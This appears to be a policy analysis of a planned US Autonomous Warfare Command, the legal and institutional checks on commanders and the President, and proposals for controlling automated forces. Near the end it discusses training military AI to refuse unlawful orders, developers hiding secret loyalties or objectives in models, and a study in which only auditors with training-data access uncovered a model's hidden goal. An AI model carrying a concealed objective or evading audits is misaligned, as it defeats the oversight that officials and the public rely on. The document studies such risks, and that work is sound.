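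The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) covers smaller drones, most uncrewed boats and ground vehicles, the software for autonomy and swarming, and defenses against drones. It leaves out the Pentagon's largest acquisition programs and aircraft as big as the Reaper. The Secretary or the Deputy Secretary can add or remove systems as they choose.

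For the programs it does cover, the manager can direct the services to change their budget requests. If, for example, the Navy asks for money to buy 200 small boats and the manager wants 400, he can tell the Navy to rewrite its request. If the Navy objects, the Deputy Secretary decides. The service secretaries must then carry out the purchases under the manager's direction, as far as the law allows. The manager may also pick the contracting office. He sets safety standards, oversees operational testing, decides when a system is ready for mass production, and can stop a system from reaching the troops. Combining these jobs should save time, but an office under pressure to deliver machines quickly will also judge whether they are safe enough.

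Hegseth put the manager in charge of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's missions and money, but its staff stayed where they were. He also specified that the manager's authority over people in other organizations "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces." The memorandum therefore took power from the services as suppliers but did not give it to anyone who commands troops in battle.

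Two less conspicuous provisions give the manager some control over information. He can classify information about uncrewed systems, though he needs a formal delegation to classify it as top secret. Other Pentagon organizations must coordinate with him before they talk to Congress about designing, testing or buying the systems in his portfolio. A Navy official with doubts about a boat's software can still answer a senator's question, but the manager will probably know about the conversation beforehand. Officials who oversee Special Operations Command had trouble getting information from it, although it had less control over its subject than the manager has over uncrewed systems.

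### Project Agincourt and the service components

Hegseth announced the command in a speech to junior officers and enlisted leaders at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia. "We will fuse procurement with operations at scale," he said, according to Vincent. He assigned the preparations to a team called Project Agincourt, which is to spend the next year testing what he called "warfighting acquisition." Soldiers who use the machines would work directly with the companies that make them, testing and correcting them in short cycles. Decisions and money would move closer to frontline units.

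The manager's office leads the project, according to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a news item based on the department's release. Hegseth put Owen West and Max Strasiser in charge of that office. West, who heads the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology companies, handles risk, money and scale. Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief and the first enlisted SEAL to graduate from the Navy's test pilot school, handles the problems of using the machines in combat. Neither is a general or an admiral, but Hegseth said a four-star commander would arrive "soon" to prepare for the new headquarters.

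Each service will also form a component command, and the Army moved first. Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, reported that an October 1 memorandum directed the Army's vice chief of staff to establish a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Myers (2026), in *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command*, called it the Futures and Autonomy Command and described it as a conversion of an existing organization.

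The services would keep some influence over uncrewed forces under the new commander because component leaders also answer to their own services. The Army, for example, would still influence careers, training and supply, though less so if the new commander controlled the funding. The Army's choice of the Futures and Concepts Command, which was not a combat unit, also suggests that it expects its component to develop forces more than to fight.

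### Buying weapons and using them under one commander

An ordinary combatant commander can organize the uncrewed boats he has as he likes, but he cannot decide which boats to buy. If an enemy starts jamming their radios, he reports the problem to the Navy and waits for a new radio. Under Hegseth's plan, an engineer on the same pier as the crew might see the problem, change the radio and get a contract for a hundred more, without an argument between two headquarters. That speed could matter a lot in a war where drones go out of date within weeks.

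The delay also lets other people influence the design, including whether anyone has to check the facts before a boat fires. A regional commander who wants boats that fire on an order directly from his headquarters has to persuade the Navy to buy them, but a commander who writes his own requirements and signs his own contracts could ask for that design himself, subject to Pentagon policy and any limits Congress had put on the money.

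Hegseth's words can also support a more decentralized plan. If hundreds of frontline units chose their own drones, no single officer would control the designs, and an unlawful order might have to work across more kinds of machines. But many designs would be harder to connect and repair, which is partly why the manager sets common technical standards. Whether power rests with the units or headquarters will depend on who controls the money and the software.

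Special Operations Command is the obvious precedent. The table compares that command's powers with the manager's and with what Hegseth had announced by the end of 2026.

| Power | Special Operations Command | Manager for uncrewed systems | Planned Autonomous Warfare Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Buys what is peculiar to special operations | Directs most uncrewed programs, except the largest | Would take part in buying; extent undecided |
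| Budget | Proposes and controls spending on its forces | Can direct changes to the services' requests | "Service-like," without details |
| Testing | Works on equipment it develops | Oversees testing and can halt fielding | Undecided |
| Careers | The services promote; the commander monitors | Comments on the performance of borrowed staff | New job specialties within the services |
| Operations | Usually prepares forces; can command selected missions | None | Undecided |
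| Civilian overseer | Assistant secretary for special operations | Deputy Secretary | No dedicated official announced |

Special Operations Command can buy only equipment "peculiar" to special operations, such as a gunship's weapons but not the aircraft itself. If Congress gave the new commander similar power over equipment peculiar to autonomous warfare, the limit would be much looser. Almost everything about an uncrewed boat, including the hull, is peculiar to uncrewed operations, so the commander might be able to buy the whole boat.

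Special operations have also stayed a small part of the armed forces, while machines could take over much of every service's work. The $54 billion request equaled about 5 percent of the $1.07 trillion that Senate appropriators recommended for defense in fiscal 2027. The new commander might never control most of the $54 billion, because the request was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and came months before Hegseth announced the command. But if the exception to the 1986 division grows with automation, it could eventually apply to most of the force.

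### Would it command operations or supply other commanders?

Much of what officials have said suggests that the new command would supply forces to other commands. The department described the goal as scaling autonomous warfare across the joint force, and "service-like" powers are mostly for supplying forces. A congressional official explained the Senate's version by asking how to prepare autonomous systems and "deliver those in a coherent way to combatant commanders." Under this model, the new headquarters would train drone units and send them to the regional commands, as the Navy sends destroyers.

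Other evidence suggests that the command would also direct forces in combat. Officials chose a combatant command, which directs forces, when they could have expanded an office like the manager's. Hegseth also spoke of fusing procurement with operations, which goes further than improving procurement. The new command could also run only selected missions, as Special Operations Command does.

If the command only supplied forces to other commands, the separation between raising forces and using them would remain. However, its commander would be a four-star officer with no equivalent of the Secretary of the Navy above him unless someone created one. If he also ran operations, one officer could choose a weapon, write its budget and order its use. He would still need Congress to pay for it and the Secretary of Defense to give him a mission.

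Even a headquarters that only supplied machines might keep more influence over them than a service now has over a ship. It may keep sending software to uncrewed boats for years, and one update could change how the boats respond to orders in every region at once. A headquarters that wrote the updates could have real power over weapons that formally belonged to other commanders. Those commanders could refuse updates only if they had the technical means and the staff to notice what had changed.

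The same arrangement could help the civilians above the commander. A Secretary who wanted every uncrewed boat to reject orders from an unauthorized officer could give that instruction to one headquarters instead of to each service. He could also use that headquarters to remove a safeguard everywhere. The new command might therefore be more useful to a Secretary or President who has a cooperative general in the post than to an ambitious general, whom the Secretary can dismiss.

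### The case for a separate command

Hegseth complained in his June memorandum that adversaries build millions of uncrewed systems a year while the United States has been slow to field them at scale. MITRE (2025), a nonprofit that does research for the government, had argued more generally that combatant commanders often wait too long for equipment because the people who set requirements work to a different timetable from the people who buy the equipment. It cited Special Operations Command as one precedent to learn from.

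MITRE's argument supports giving commanders purchasing powers more clearly than it supports creating a new command. Its main example was the Indo-Pacific headquarters, which already existed and whose staff knew the region. If speed is the aim, the Pentagon could let the Indo-Pacific commander buy more of his own drones.

Replicator is a better reason for a separate organization. Before units can use thousands of new drones, somebody has to train the operators, supply the spare parts and decide who gets what. Congressional officials thought a new command could coordinate this work. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate committee, said it "would standardize the way" the services use uncrewed systems in combat.

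Another danger is that no service will make the work a priority. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can the Latest Plan for CYBERCOM Stave Off Calls* quotes a critic who blames Cyber Command's problems on cyber operations being no service's top priority. Senators Nunn and Cohen made much the same complaint about special operations in 1986. The complaint is less convincing for drones in 2026, when the services were buying many of them and creating new jobs for their operators. But a service that is enthusiastic about drones in general may still not pay for cheap ones that compete with its ships and aircraft.

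Congressional officials also cited Ukraine, which set up separate Unmanned Systems Forces in 2024, and Russia, which followed in 2025. The comparison is loose because Ukraine is fighting one war, mostly on its own territory, and has no worldwide regional commands whose work a new headquarters could duplicate. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the ability to adapt. Much of Ukraine's adaptability comes from developers' technicians at the front. Its experience supports close contact between soldiers and manufacturers, which a four-star headquarters might help or hinder.

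### Doubts about need and force structure

The first organized objections came months before Hegseth's speech, in response to the Senate's proposal. Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots* collected several, mostly from people skeptical of large defense budgets. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute noted that Hegseth, who had wanted to cut the number of four-star officers by 20 percent, would now add a four-star post. He also predicted that the command would become "a sales team" for robots. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities expected it to duplicate others' work.

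Logan's second point is about civilian control. A commander whose rank, staff and budget depend on uncrewed systems has an interest in telling the Secretary that they work. The service chiefs have the same interest in vouching for their ships, tanks and aircraft, but they compete with one another, so the Secretary can use one chief's advice to question another's. If a single headquarters had most of the test data and most of the experts on autonomy, the Secretary would have fewer places to get a second opinion.

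Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute objected that many robots will become part of an individual soldier's equipment. A combatant command normally covers a region or a function, and this one would cover a class of tools. Carr thinks such tools belong with the smallest units in each service. David Deptula, who leads an aerospace institute that weapons contractors help fund, warned that central control could make drones less responsive to the commanders who need them most. If a regional commander had to ask another four-star officer for drones during a battle, an enemy could exploit the delay.

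Deptula's objection is strong against a command that keeps control of its drones during operations, but weaker against one that hands them over before the fighting starts. Carr's objection applies to both, because even a command that only supplies drones needs to decide whether it is responsible for the small ones in an infantry platoon.

The Air & Space Forces Association's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026), sent to the Senate committee's leaders on July 6, praised the proposal's intention but objected that the plan would "greatly complicate" the matter it addresses. The association promotes the interests of the Air Force and Space Force. Supporters of the individual services have opposed the loss of programs and missions since 1947, so the letter is weak evidence that the command would fail and better evidence that the bill would meet resistance.

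Another problem with Hegseth's plan is where the command's forces would come from. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) lists this as one of two obstacles. Most American drone operators belong to brigades, ships and squadrons that use drones alongside other weapons. If the Pentagon moved the operators to the new command, those units would lose part of their strength. If it left them in place, the commander might have a large headquarters and few forces. The commander could recruit new units instead, but the services would have to supply the people.

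### Money from a one-time bill

The other obstacle is money. The Pentagon expected to fund the command's launch through a reconciliation bill, but the bill's passage was in doubt in October, Myers reported. Reconciliation is a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending and tax measures by a simple majority. Nearly all the new money requested for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group also depended on the bill, according to Inside Government Contracts.

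Senate appropriators dislike funding defense through reconciliation. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they complained that one-time money gives companies little reason to expand their factories. It also does not continue automatically when Congress fails to pass a budget on time and extends the previous year's spending. Almost a year after Congress passed the last reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the defense money in it. The appropriators recommended about $92 billion more in ordinary annual spending than the administration had requested, for needs including drones and defenses against them, so some of the work could continue without reconciliation.

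The type of funding also affects how closely Congress can monitor it. Annual appropriations let members ask about last year's spending before they approve the next year's. A headquarters that starts with several years of funding has less reason to worry about whether they will approve more. At an April 2026 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a senator complained that a $1.6 billion increase for special operations in the previous reconciliation law "was not fully applied" as Congress intended.

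### What needs legislation

Section 161 of Title 10 already lets the President create a combatant command through the Secretary, with the Chairman's advice, and prescribe its forces. President Trump did this for Space Command in 2018. If Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) only permitted a new headquarters, it would have given the President no new power. The purchasing and testing powers that came with the proposal would have mattered more.

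Hegseth's department said it would work with Congress on legislation for the new command. Some of what the commander would want is already within the executive's reach, and some is not:

- The President can create the headquarters and give it missions.
- The Secretary can assign it forces and, under section 165, shift some support work from the services to a combatant command.
- The Secretary can delegate some purchasing authority, as he did for the manager.
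- The Senate must confirm the four-star commander.
- Congress must provide the money.
- Only Congress can write purchasing and budget powers into law for the commander, as it did for Special Operations Command.

A Secretary who delegates powers to the commander by memorandum can take them back the same way, so the commander stays dependent on him. Powers set in statute would be harder for a later Secretary to cut back, though the commander would still work under that Secretary's authority. Congress could also attach limits, reporting requirements and a civilian overseer to the statute. If Hegseth built most of the command by memorandum, he would keep tight control over its commander and have less to explain to Congress.

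Congress can also withhold money to obstruct a command that the President is entitled to create, as it did with the plan to merge existing commands. In *Reshaping Defense*, Cancian (2026) expected all of Hegseth's recent initiatives to face a long process.

Section 917 would have legal force only if it survived negotiations between the two chambers and became law. The December 8 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on the Defense Innovation Unit's responsibilities and on making certain small drones work together. Both subjects overlap with the manager's work, whether or not the command is created.

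### Which civilian would oversee it

The commander would answer to the Secretary on operations, like every other combatant commander. Someone would also have to question his purchases, read his test results and compare his budget with the services' needs. Hegseth did not name an official to do this when he announced the command.

The Deputy Secretary is the most likely candidate, because the manager already reports to him. He receives a written update each month and an in-person briefing each quarter, and he chairs a board that includes the three service secretaries, two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman. The service secretaries have good reason to speak up there, because the manager can redirect their money. But the Deputy Secretary helps run the whole department and could give uncrewed systems only a small part of his time.

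Congress could instead create an assistant secretary for autonomous warfare, or extend the duties of the one for special operations. Extending that job would be a poor choice unless the office grew a great deal, because it already has too few people to follow most of Special Operations Command's programs. A commander with several times the money could overwhelm such an office even while disclosing everything to it.

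Project Agincourt lets a civilian, West, direct the services' uncrewed programs. If the new commander takes over the manager's powers in 2027, that control will pass from a civilian office to a military one. The Pentagon could avoid this by keeping the manager separate and making the commander ask him for equipment, but that would bring back some of the delay Hegseth wants to remove.

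## Which checks still bind each post when there are few operators

Whoever oversees the Autonomous Warfare Command, its commander will face the checks that already apply to other senior officers. The Senate has to confirm him, the President can remove him, and Congress funds his forces. Lawyers, inspectors and a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons also limit what he can do. Most of these checks apply to the people at the top, so they could still work with far fewer operators. But the President or the Secretary controls several of them, and neither is likely to use them against himself.

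### Senate confirmation

The Senate must confirm the Secretary, the Chairman and every combatant commander. Confirmation usually takes weeks or months and does little to check a person once they are in the job, though a hearing can make later oversight easier. The Armed Services Committee routinely asks military nominees to promise to give Congress their personal views on request, even if those views differ from the administration's.

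Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon planned to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027. Senators could ask the nominee how many people must act before one of his weapons fires, and who outside his headquarters could stop it. They will vote on the commander but not on the programmers. Their vote works the same way whether he has ten operators or ten thousand, and it matters more when fewer other people can restrain him.

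A President can also manage for a while without Senate-confirmed officers in these posts. In February 2025 Trump removed the Chairman, General Charles Q. Brown, and chose Dan Caine, a retired lieutenant general. Caine had held none of the posts that normally qualify an officer to be Chairman under section 152, so Trump used a waiver the law allows. The vice chairman filled in until the Senate confirmed Caine in April. In January 2026 Southern Command had only an acting head, but American forces still seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a major operation in the command's region.

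### Dismissal by the President

The President can remove the Secretary, the Chairman or a combatant commander at any time without proving misconduct, and no other formal check on a commander is as fast. A removed officer loses the post and its authority within hours, though in peacetime he normally keeps his commission unless a court-martial takes it away.

Dismissing the general in charge of a crewed force works mainly because hundreds of officers hear that he has lost his post and stop taking his orders. Uncrewed boats would accept orders from anyone with valid credentials, so the dismissal would take effect only when somebody canceled his. A civilian office that controlled the credentials could do this in minutes without having to persuade anyone. If the general's own staff controlled them, he might keep command of the boats for as long as a few loyal people helped him. Dismissal can therefore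 still work when there are few operators, but only if somebody outside the headquarters can lock the commander out.

Nobody can remove a President this quickly. Impeachment takes a majority of the House and two-thirds of the Senate.

On the day Trump removed Brown, Hegseth dismissed Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the Chief of Naval Operations, and General James Slife, the Air Force's vice chief of staff. Hegseth called Brown an honorable man but not the right one for the moment, and argued that presidents are entitled to choose their own military advisers. Five former Secretaries of Defense, including James Mattis, who had served under Trump, called the February dismissals reckless in a letter to Congress. They feared that Trump wanted to politicize the military and remove legal limits on his power. In April 2025 Trump also removed General Timothy Haugh, the head of Cyber Command, without a public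 explanation.

None of these officers had publicly refused an order, so their cases are weak evidence of what happens to one who does. They do show that a President can remove an officer who has not publicly refused an order. An officer with doubts has to assume that he could lose his post the same day he voices them. But a President who could not remove a general at will would be much more exposed to a disloyal one, and it would be hard to limit this power to protect officers who voice doubts without also protecting disloyal ones.

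### A commander with doubts

Admiral Alvin Holsey took over Southern Command in November 2024, for a tour that usually lasts about three years. The strikes on alleged drug boats in his region began in September 2025. In October Hegseth announced that Holsey would retire at the end of the year, and he left on December 12. Dan Maurer, the former military lawyer, writes that Holsey had expressed reservations about the strikes, but neither Holsey nor Hegseth gave that as the reason when the department announced his departure.

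It is therefore not established that Holsey left because of the strikes, which continued after he left. If he did object, the objection of a four-star officer responsible for the region did not stop them. His early departure led members of Congress to ask questions, which a junior officer's resignation would probably not have done.

The rule requiring the President to explain a combatant commander's early removal to Congress became law later that December. It might not have helped in Holsey's case, because an officer who retires, even under pressure, has arguably not been removed.

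Hegseth's plan to cut the number of generals and admirals by 20 percent could also affect how freely they speak. He announced it on September 30, 2026, in the same speech as the new command, according to *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. He had defended earlier cuts with the slogan "less generals, more GIs," and many officers would agree that the military has too many headquarters. But the plan gives any Secretary an ordinary reason to retire an officer, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the officer was retired to reduce numbers or because he had disagreed with his superiors. The plan alone does not show that Hegseth means to punish dissent.

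### Money and reports to Congress

Congress's power over money checks every post, including the President's, but it usually takes a year or more to work. It may also weaken as machines replace people. Congress normally funds soldiers' pay one year at a time, while money for weapons usually remains available for three years and money for ships for five. Because the founders feared standing armies, the Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at once, but government lawyers have long interpreted this limit as not covering weapons purchases. A force made up mostly of equipment therefore needs new funding from Congress less often.

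The executive has also found money elsewhere when Congress did not provide it. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the administration paid troops with about $8 billion meant for research and development. Some budget experts doubted that this was legal, but few members of Congress wanted to oppose paying soldiers. The executive may also be able to give the new command powers without new legislation. The memorandum on the command set a deadline of December 31, 2026, for conferring with Congress about the command's purchasing and service-like authorities. Vincent reports that, under the memorandum, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation follows.

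Reports to Congress are faster than budgets, but they usually come after the event. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a President must report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and must end the operation within about sixty days of that report unless Congress approves it. As the boat strikes reached that limit in November 2025, the administration told Congress that the limit did not apply. One reason it gave was that drones launched from distant ships carried out many of the strikes, so the people on the boats could not endanger American personnel. The Obama administration made a related argument about Libya in 2011, saying that the operation involved no ground troops and little risk to Americans.

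Many legal scholars reject this reading, since blowing up a boat is hostile by any ordinary meaning of the word, but no court has stopped a President from using it. The reading makes a legal limit depend on whether Americans are in danger, so a President who fought only with uncrewed forces could claim that the sixty days never began. This is the clearest example among the formal checks of how automation can weaken a restraint on the President without any change in the law.

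### Military lawyers

A uniformed lawyer, called a judge advocate, advises most commanders who approve strikes and can give an opinion in minutes, before anyone fires. The lawyer cannot forbid a strike, but a commander who ignores the advice will have trouble claiming later that he did not know the law. Since 2004, federal law has barred anyone in the Defense Department from interfering with these lawyers' independent advice, though it protects their jobs less well.

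When Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, he said he did not think they were well suited to the work and did not want lawyers acting as roadblocks to the President's orders. The former Secretaries saw a danger in that reasoning, because a lawyer who advises that an order is illegal will look like a roadblock to the person who gave it.

In March 2026 Hegseth ordered what he called a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of the department's legal offices. According to *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations* (Olay, 2026), a report by the Pentagon's own news service, he said the offices had grown bloated over twenty years and kept judge advocates away from commanders in the field. He wanted judge advocates to concentrate on military justice and the law of war, and civilian lawyers under the general counsels to take over matters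 such as acquisition and real estate. The services had 45 days to report and six months to make changes. Hegseth also said the lawyers' performance ratings should preserve their independence.

More lawyers beside commanders could strengthen this check, if they felt free to say no. Hegseth's division of legal work is less reassuring for automated weapons. A lawyer can look at a crew's attack on a missile battery, but when software decides how a boat responds, the most important legal advice may come years earlier, from the lawyer who reviews the design. That review concerns both the law of war and acquisition, so the division does not clearly settle who should do it. Moving the review to the general counsels, who are civilian political appointees, would take a career officer out of the decision. The change would still be smaller than it might seem, because a President can also replace the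 top judge advocates.

### Inspectors general

An inspector general investigates misconduct and waste, usually over months. The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate commanders, the Chairman and the Secretary, but not the President. The Secretary can block an inquiry into operational plans and certain other secret matters on national security grounds, but Congress must then be told.

One recent inquiry examined the Secretary himself. In March 2025 Hegseth shared the timing of air strikes on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for an investigation, and the inspector general's report, published in December, found that he had put the operation at risk. Hegseth said the report cleared him, and he kept his job. The inspector general's office established the facts against a Secretary's wishes, but it took eight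 months and had no power to do more than report them.

The inspectors are easy to remove. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen others, citing changing priorities, without giving Congress the thirty days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. The same month, Hegseth said that complainers and poor performers were abusing the military's complaint system, and promised to end anonymous complaints. False complaints can ruin a career, but a sailor who reports an admiral has good reason to want anonymity.

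Smaller crews would leave inspectors with fewer witnesses, but machines could partly make up for this by recording every order and sensor image. Such a record would be more reliable than a sailor's memory, but only if the inspector knew to ask for it and nobody in the headquarters could alter it.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's main rule on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

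Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. They also check that operators can switch functions off, that realistic tests have taken place and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

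For the uncrewed boats and the missile battery, the need for senior review depends on who picks the target. If the boats patrol a coast and attack any battery they find, they are autonomous and need the review. If headquarters picks one battery and orders the boats to destroy it, they are semi-autonomous and exempt, although they have no crew in either case. The directive limits how much a machine may decide, but it sets no minimum number of people who must take part in an attack, and one operator can supply the required judgment. Even full compliance would therefore leave the problem of few operators largely unsolved.

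In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop." That describes the department's practice better than the directive's text, which sets out how to approve weapons that select targets by themselves. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the standard does not require an operator to be in constant control. It found no reports that the United States was using fully autonomous weapons to attack.

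The directive restrains a combatant commander fairly well. He must use a weapon as the reviewers approved it, and he may not modify a semi-autonomous weapon to choose its own targets without a new approval. Only the Vice Chairman and the three under secretaries can request a waiver, in cases of "urgent military need," and the Deputy Secretary decides whether to grant it.

The new commander might have both the duty to design and test weapons and the duty to use them properly. The directive gives the first to the service secretaries, the defense agencies and the head of Special Operations Command, and the second to combatant commanders, so he would have both if the department treated the Autonomous Warfare Command like Special Operations Command. He would still need the senior review for a new autonomous weapon. But a later software change needs another review only if it "substantially" alters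 such things as the weapon's algorithms, missions or targets, and his own staff would probably be the first to judge whether it did.

The directive is a much weaker check on the Secretary, whose department wrote it and can rewrite it. Congress has added a little protection in the defense act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Secretary to notify Congress within thirty days of any waiver and give the reason, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The military could still use a weapon extensively in that time.

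On June 5, 2026, Trump ordered the department to update the directive within ninety days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contained the order, criticized earlier administrations for slowing AI with "undue bureaucracy," but it also called for controllable systems and held commanders accountable for their use. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth with concerns that a hurried revision might shorten testing or leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text seems to have become public by early December.

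The review also depends on the offices that support it. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon's independent test office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programs on one fast-track purchasing route. The administration then proposed to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) found that the office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October, recommended that the department settle who does what in its forum on responsible AI and how often the forum should meet. By its own count, the department had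 378 uses of AI to track.

### Whether a supplier can refuse

Companies that supply AI do not answer to the Secretary as officers do, but the department can turn to other vendors when a company refuses its terms. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to keep two limits in its Pentagon contract, against use in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. The department demanded use for "all lawful purposes." When the company refused, the department designated it a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. By June 2026 the department had canceled Anthropic's contracts and was removing its tools, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the two sides were in a legal battle.

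Trump's June memorandum went further, directing agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a military AI system without government approval, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. The administration has a strong practical argument, since troops could die if a vendor switched off their software during a battle. There is also a democratic argument, because nobody elected the company. Horowitz asked in reply how losing a leading AI company's technology would help the country.

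A supplier can therefore decline to sell, which may delay a project while the department finds a replacement. The delay will probably be short, because several rival companies are willing to accept the government's terms. The memorandum is meant to prevent the supplier from intervening once the software is in use.

### The checks compared

| Check | Commander | Chairman | Secretary | President | Speed | Does it need many operators? |
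|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate confirmation | Strong, before he takes the post | Strong, before he takes the post | Strong, before he takes the post | None | Weeks or months | No |
| Dismissal | Strong | Strong | Strong | Impeachment only | Hours; impeachment takes much longer | No, if someone else controls access to the machines |
| Appropriations | Strong | Slight, since he commands no forces | Strong | Strong | A year or more | Partly; weapons money lasts longer than pay |
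| Reports to Congress | Moderate | Slight | Moderate | Moderate | Days to months | Partly; the war powers limit may depend on troops in danger |
| Military lawyers | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Minutes to days | Partly; advice moves from each attack to the design |
| Inspectors general | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | None | Months | Yes, for witnesses |
| Directive 3000.09 | Strong on autonomous weapons | Slight | Weak | None | Before a weapon enters use | No |
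| Refusal by a supplier | Weak | Slight | Weak | Weak | Before a contract | No |

A commander who acts alone is vulnerable because the President can dismiss him the same day, the directive limits what he can do to his weapons, and Congress and the Secretary can both cut off his money. Few of these checks depend on his having a large force. A Secretary who acts without the President's support is not much safer, since the President can dismiss him just as quickly.

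Dismissal no longer works as a check if the President gives an illegal order and the commander is willing to carry it out, because the President can remove any officer in the way. He can also replace the lawyers and the inspector general, and order a revision of the directive. Congress still controls funding, and the courts may rule against him, but neither is likely to act on the night of an attack. Only the people who have to carry out the order could stop it that fast, and automation removes most of them. The President would then need little more than a willing commander. The Senate's best chance to judge whether a nominee would carry out an illegal order comes before it confirms him.

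## Proposals for dividing authority over automated forces

A President with a willing commander could misuse an automated force long before Congress or a court responded. Most proposals for preventing this would require someone else to agree before the force can act, or would design the machines to reject improper orders.

These proposals can be compared by how each would handle an order to move a large uncrewed force to a new mission within an hour. Suppose Northern Command, which covers North America, has 1,000 armed drones patrolling the Atlantic. In the lawful case, intelligence officers learn that a cargo ship nearing Virginia is about to launch attack drones at a naval base, and the President orders the force to stop the ship. In the unlawful case, someone orders the same drones to Washington to keep members of Congress out of the Capitol. That order might come from a general acting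 alone, or from the President through a general willing to pass it on.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Forethought wants developers to train military AI to obey the law and refuse illegal orders. The human chain of command would stay the same, but the AI at the bottom could also refuse an order. The developer would write a model spec, a document describing how the system should behave, and train the system to follow it. The Pentagon would put similar requirements into its contracts. Before any military unit received the system, independent teams would try to trick it into breaking the rules.

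Forethought also wants government AI, where possible, to follow only orders that fit the official purposes of the institution it serves. That would rule out loyalty to one person, so the drones would obey the President as the holder of the office.

A developer might still build a secret loyalty into a system that passes ordinary tests. Forethought cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed. Pentagon inspectors would therefore need to examine how a company built its system as well as test the finished drone.

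Machines like these would probably stop the general who acts alone, because he could not show that the President or the Secretary had given him the mission. The President's order is harder for them to recognize as illegal. Flying to Washington and circling the Capitol breaks no obvious law, since the drones could be there to protect the building. The order is illegal because of its purpose, which nobody has to disclose to the machines. Forethought also admits that some steps toward a coup may be legal.

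Forethought suggests, more tentatively, a cruder rule that might work better. Under it, autonomous weapons would never fire on citizens at home, and human troops would have to deal with any human insurrection. Engineers could enforce much of this by locking the drones' weapons over American soil. Forethought makes an exception for foreign invaders and AI systems. In the Virginia case, for example, the drones may have to shoot down attackers above the naval base. But a President could abuse the exception by calling his opponents foreign agents.

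Anyone who can change the software can undo these rules. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards, but it expects some to be hard to remove, partly because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic weakens that argument, since the department turned to other suppliers. Forethought is more convincing when it argues that many people would seize power only if it were easy. A safeguard that takes a week of visible work to remove might deter such people.

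### Approval by several officials

Forethought describes two ways to keep one person from controlling too many weapons. One is to keep lower-level officers in charge of small groups of weapons, so that a general can move the whole force only through those officers. If twenty officers had fifty drones each, they could all act on the lawful order at once, with little delay. But if fifteen refused the unlawful order, the general would still have 250 drones, which might be enough to close the Capitol. He could also take drones away from reluctant officers unless Congress or the Secretary forbade it, because section 164 lets him organize his forces as he considers necessary.

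The other way is to let the force act as a single unit, but only after several people have approved the order. Larger changes in strategic objectives could require more approvals, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order. The drones would check for the approvals before moving. American nuclear missile crews already work under a similar rule, which prevents one officer from launching alone but gives nobody a veto over the President.

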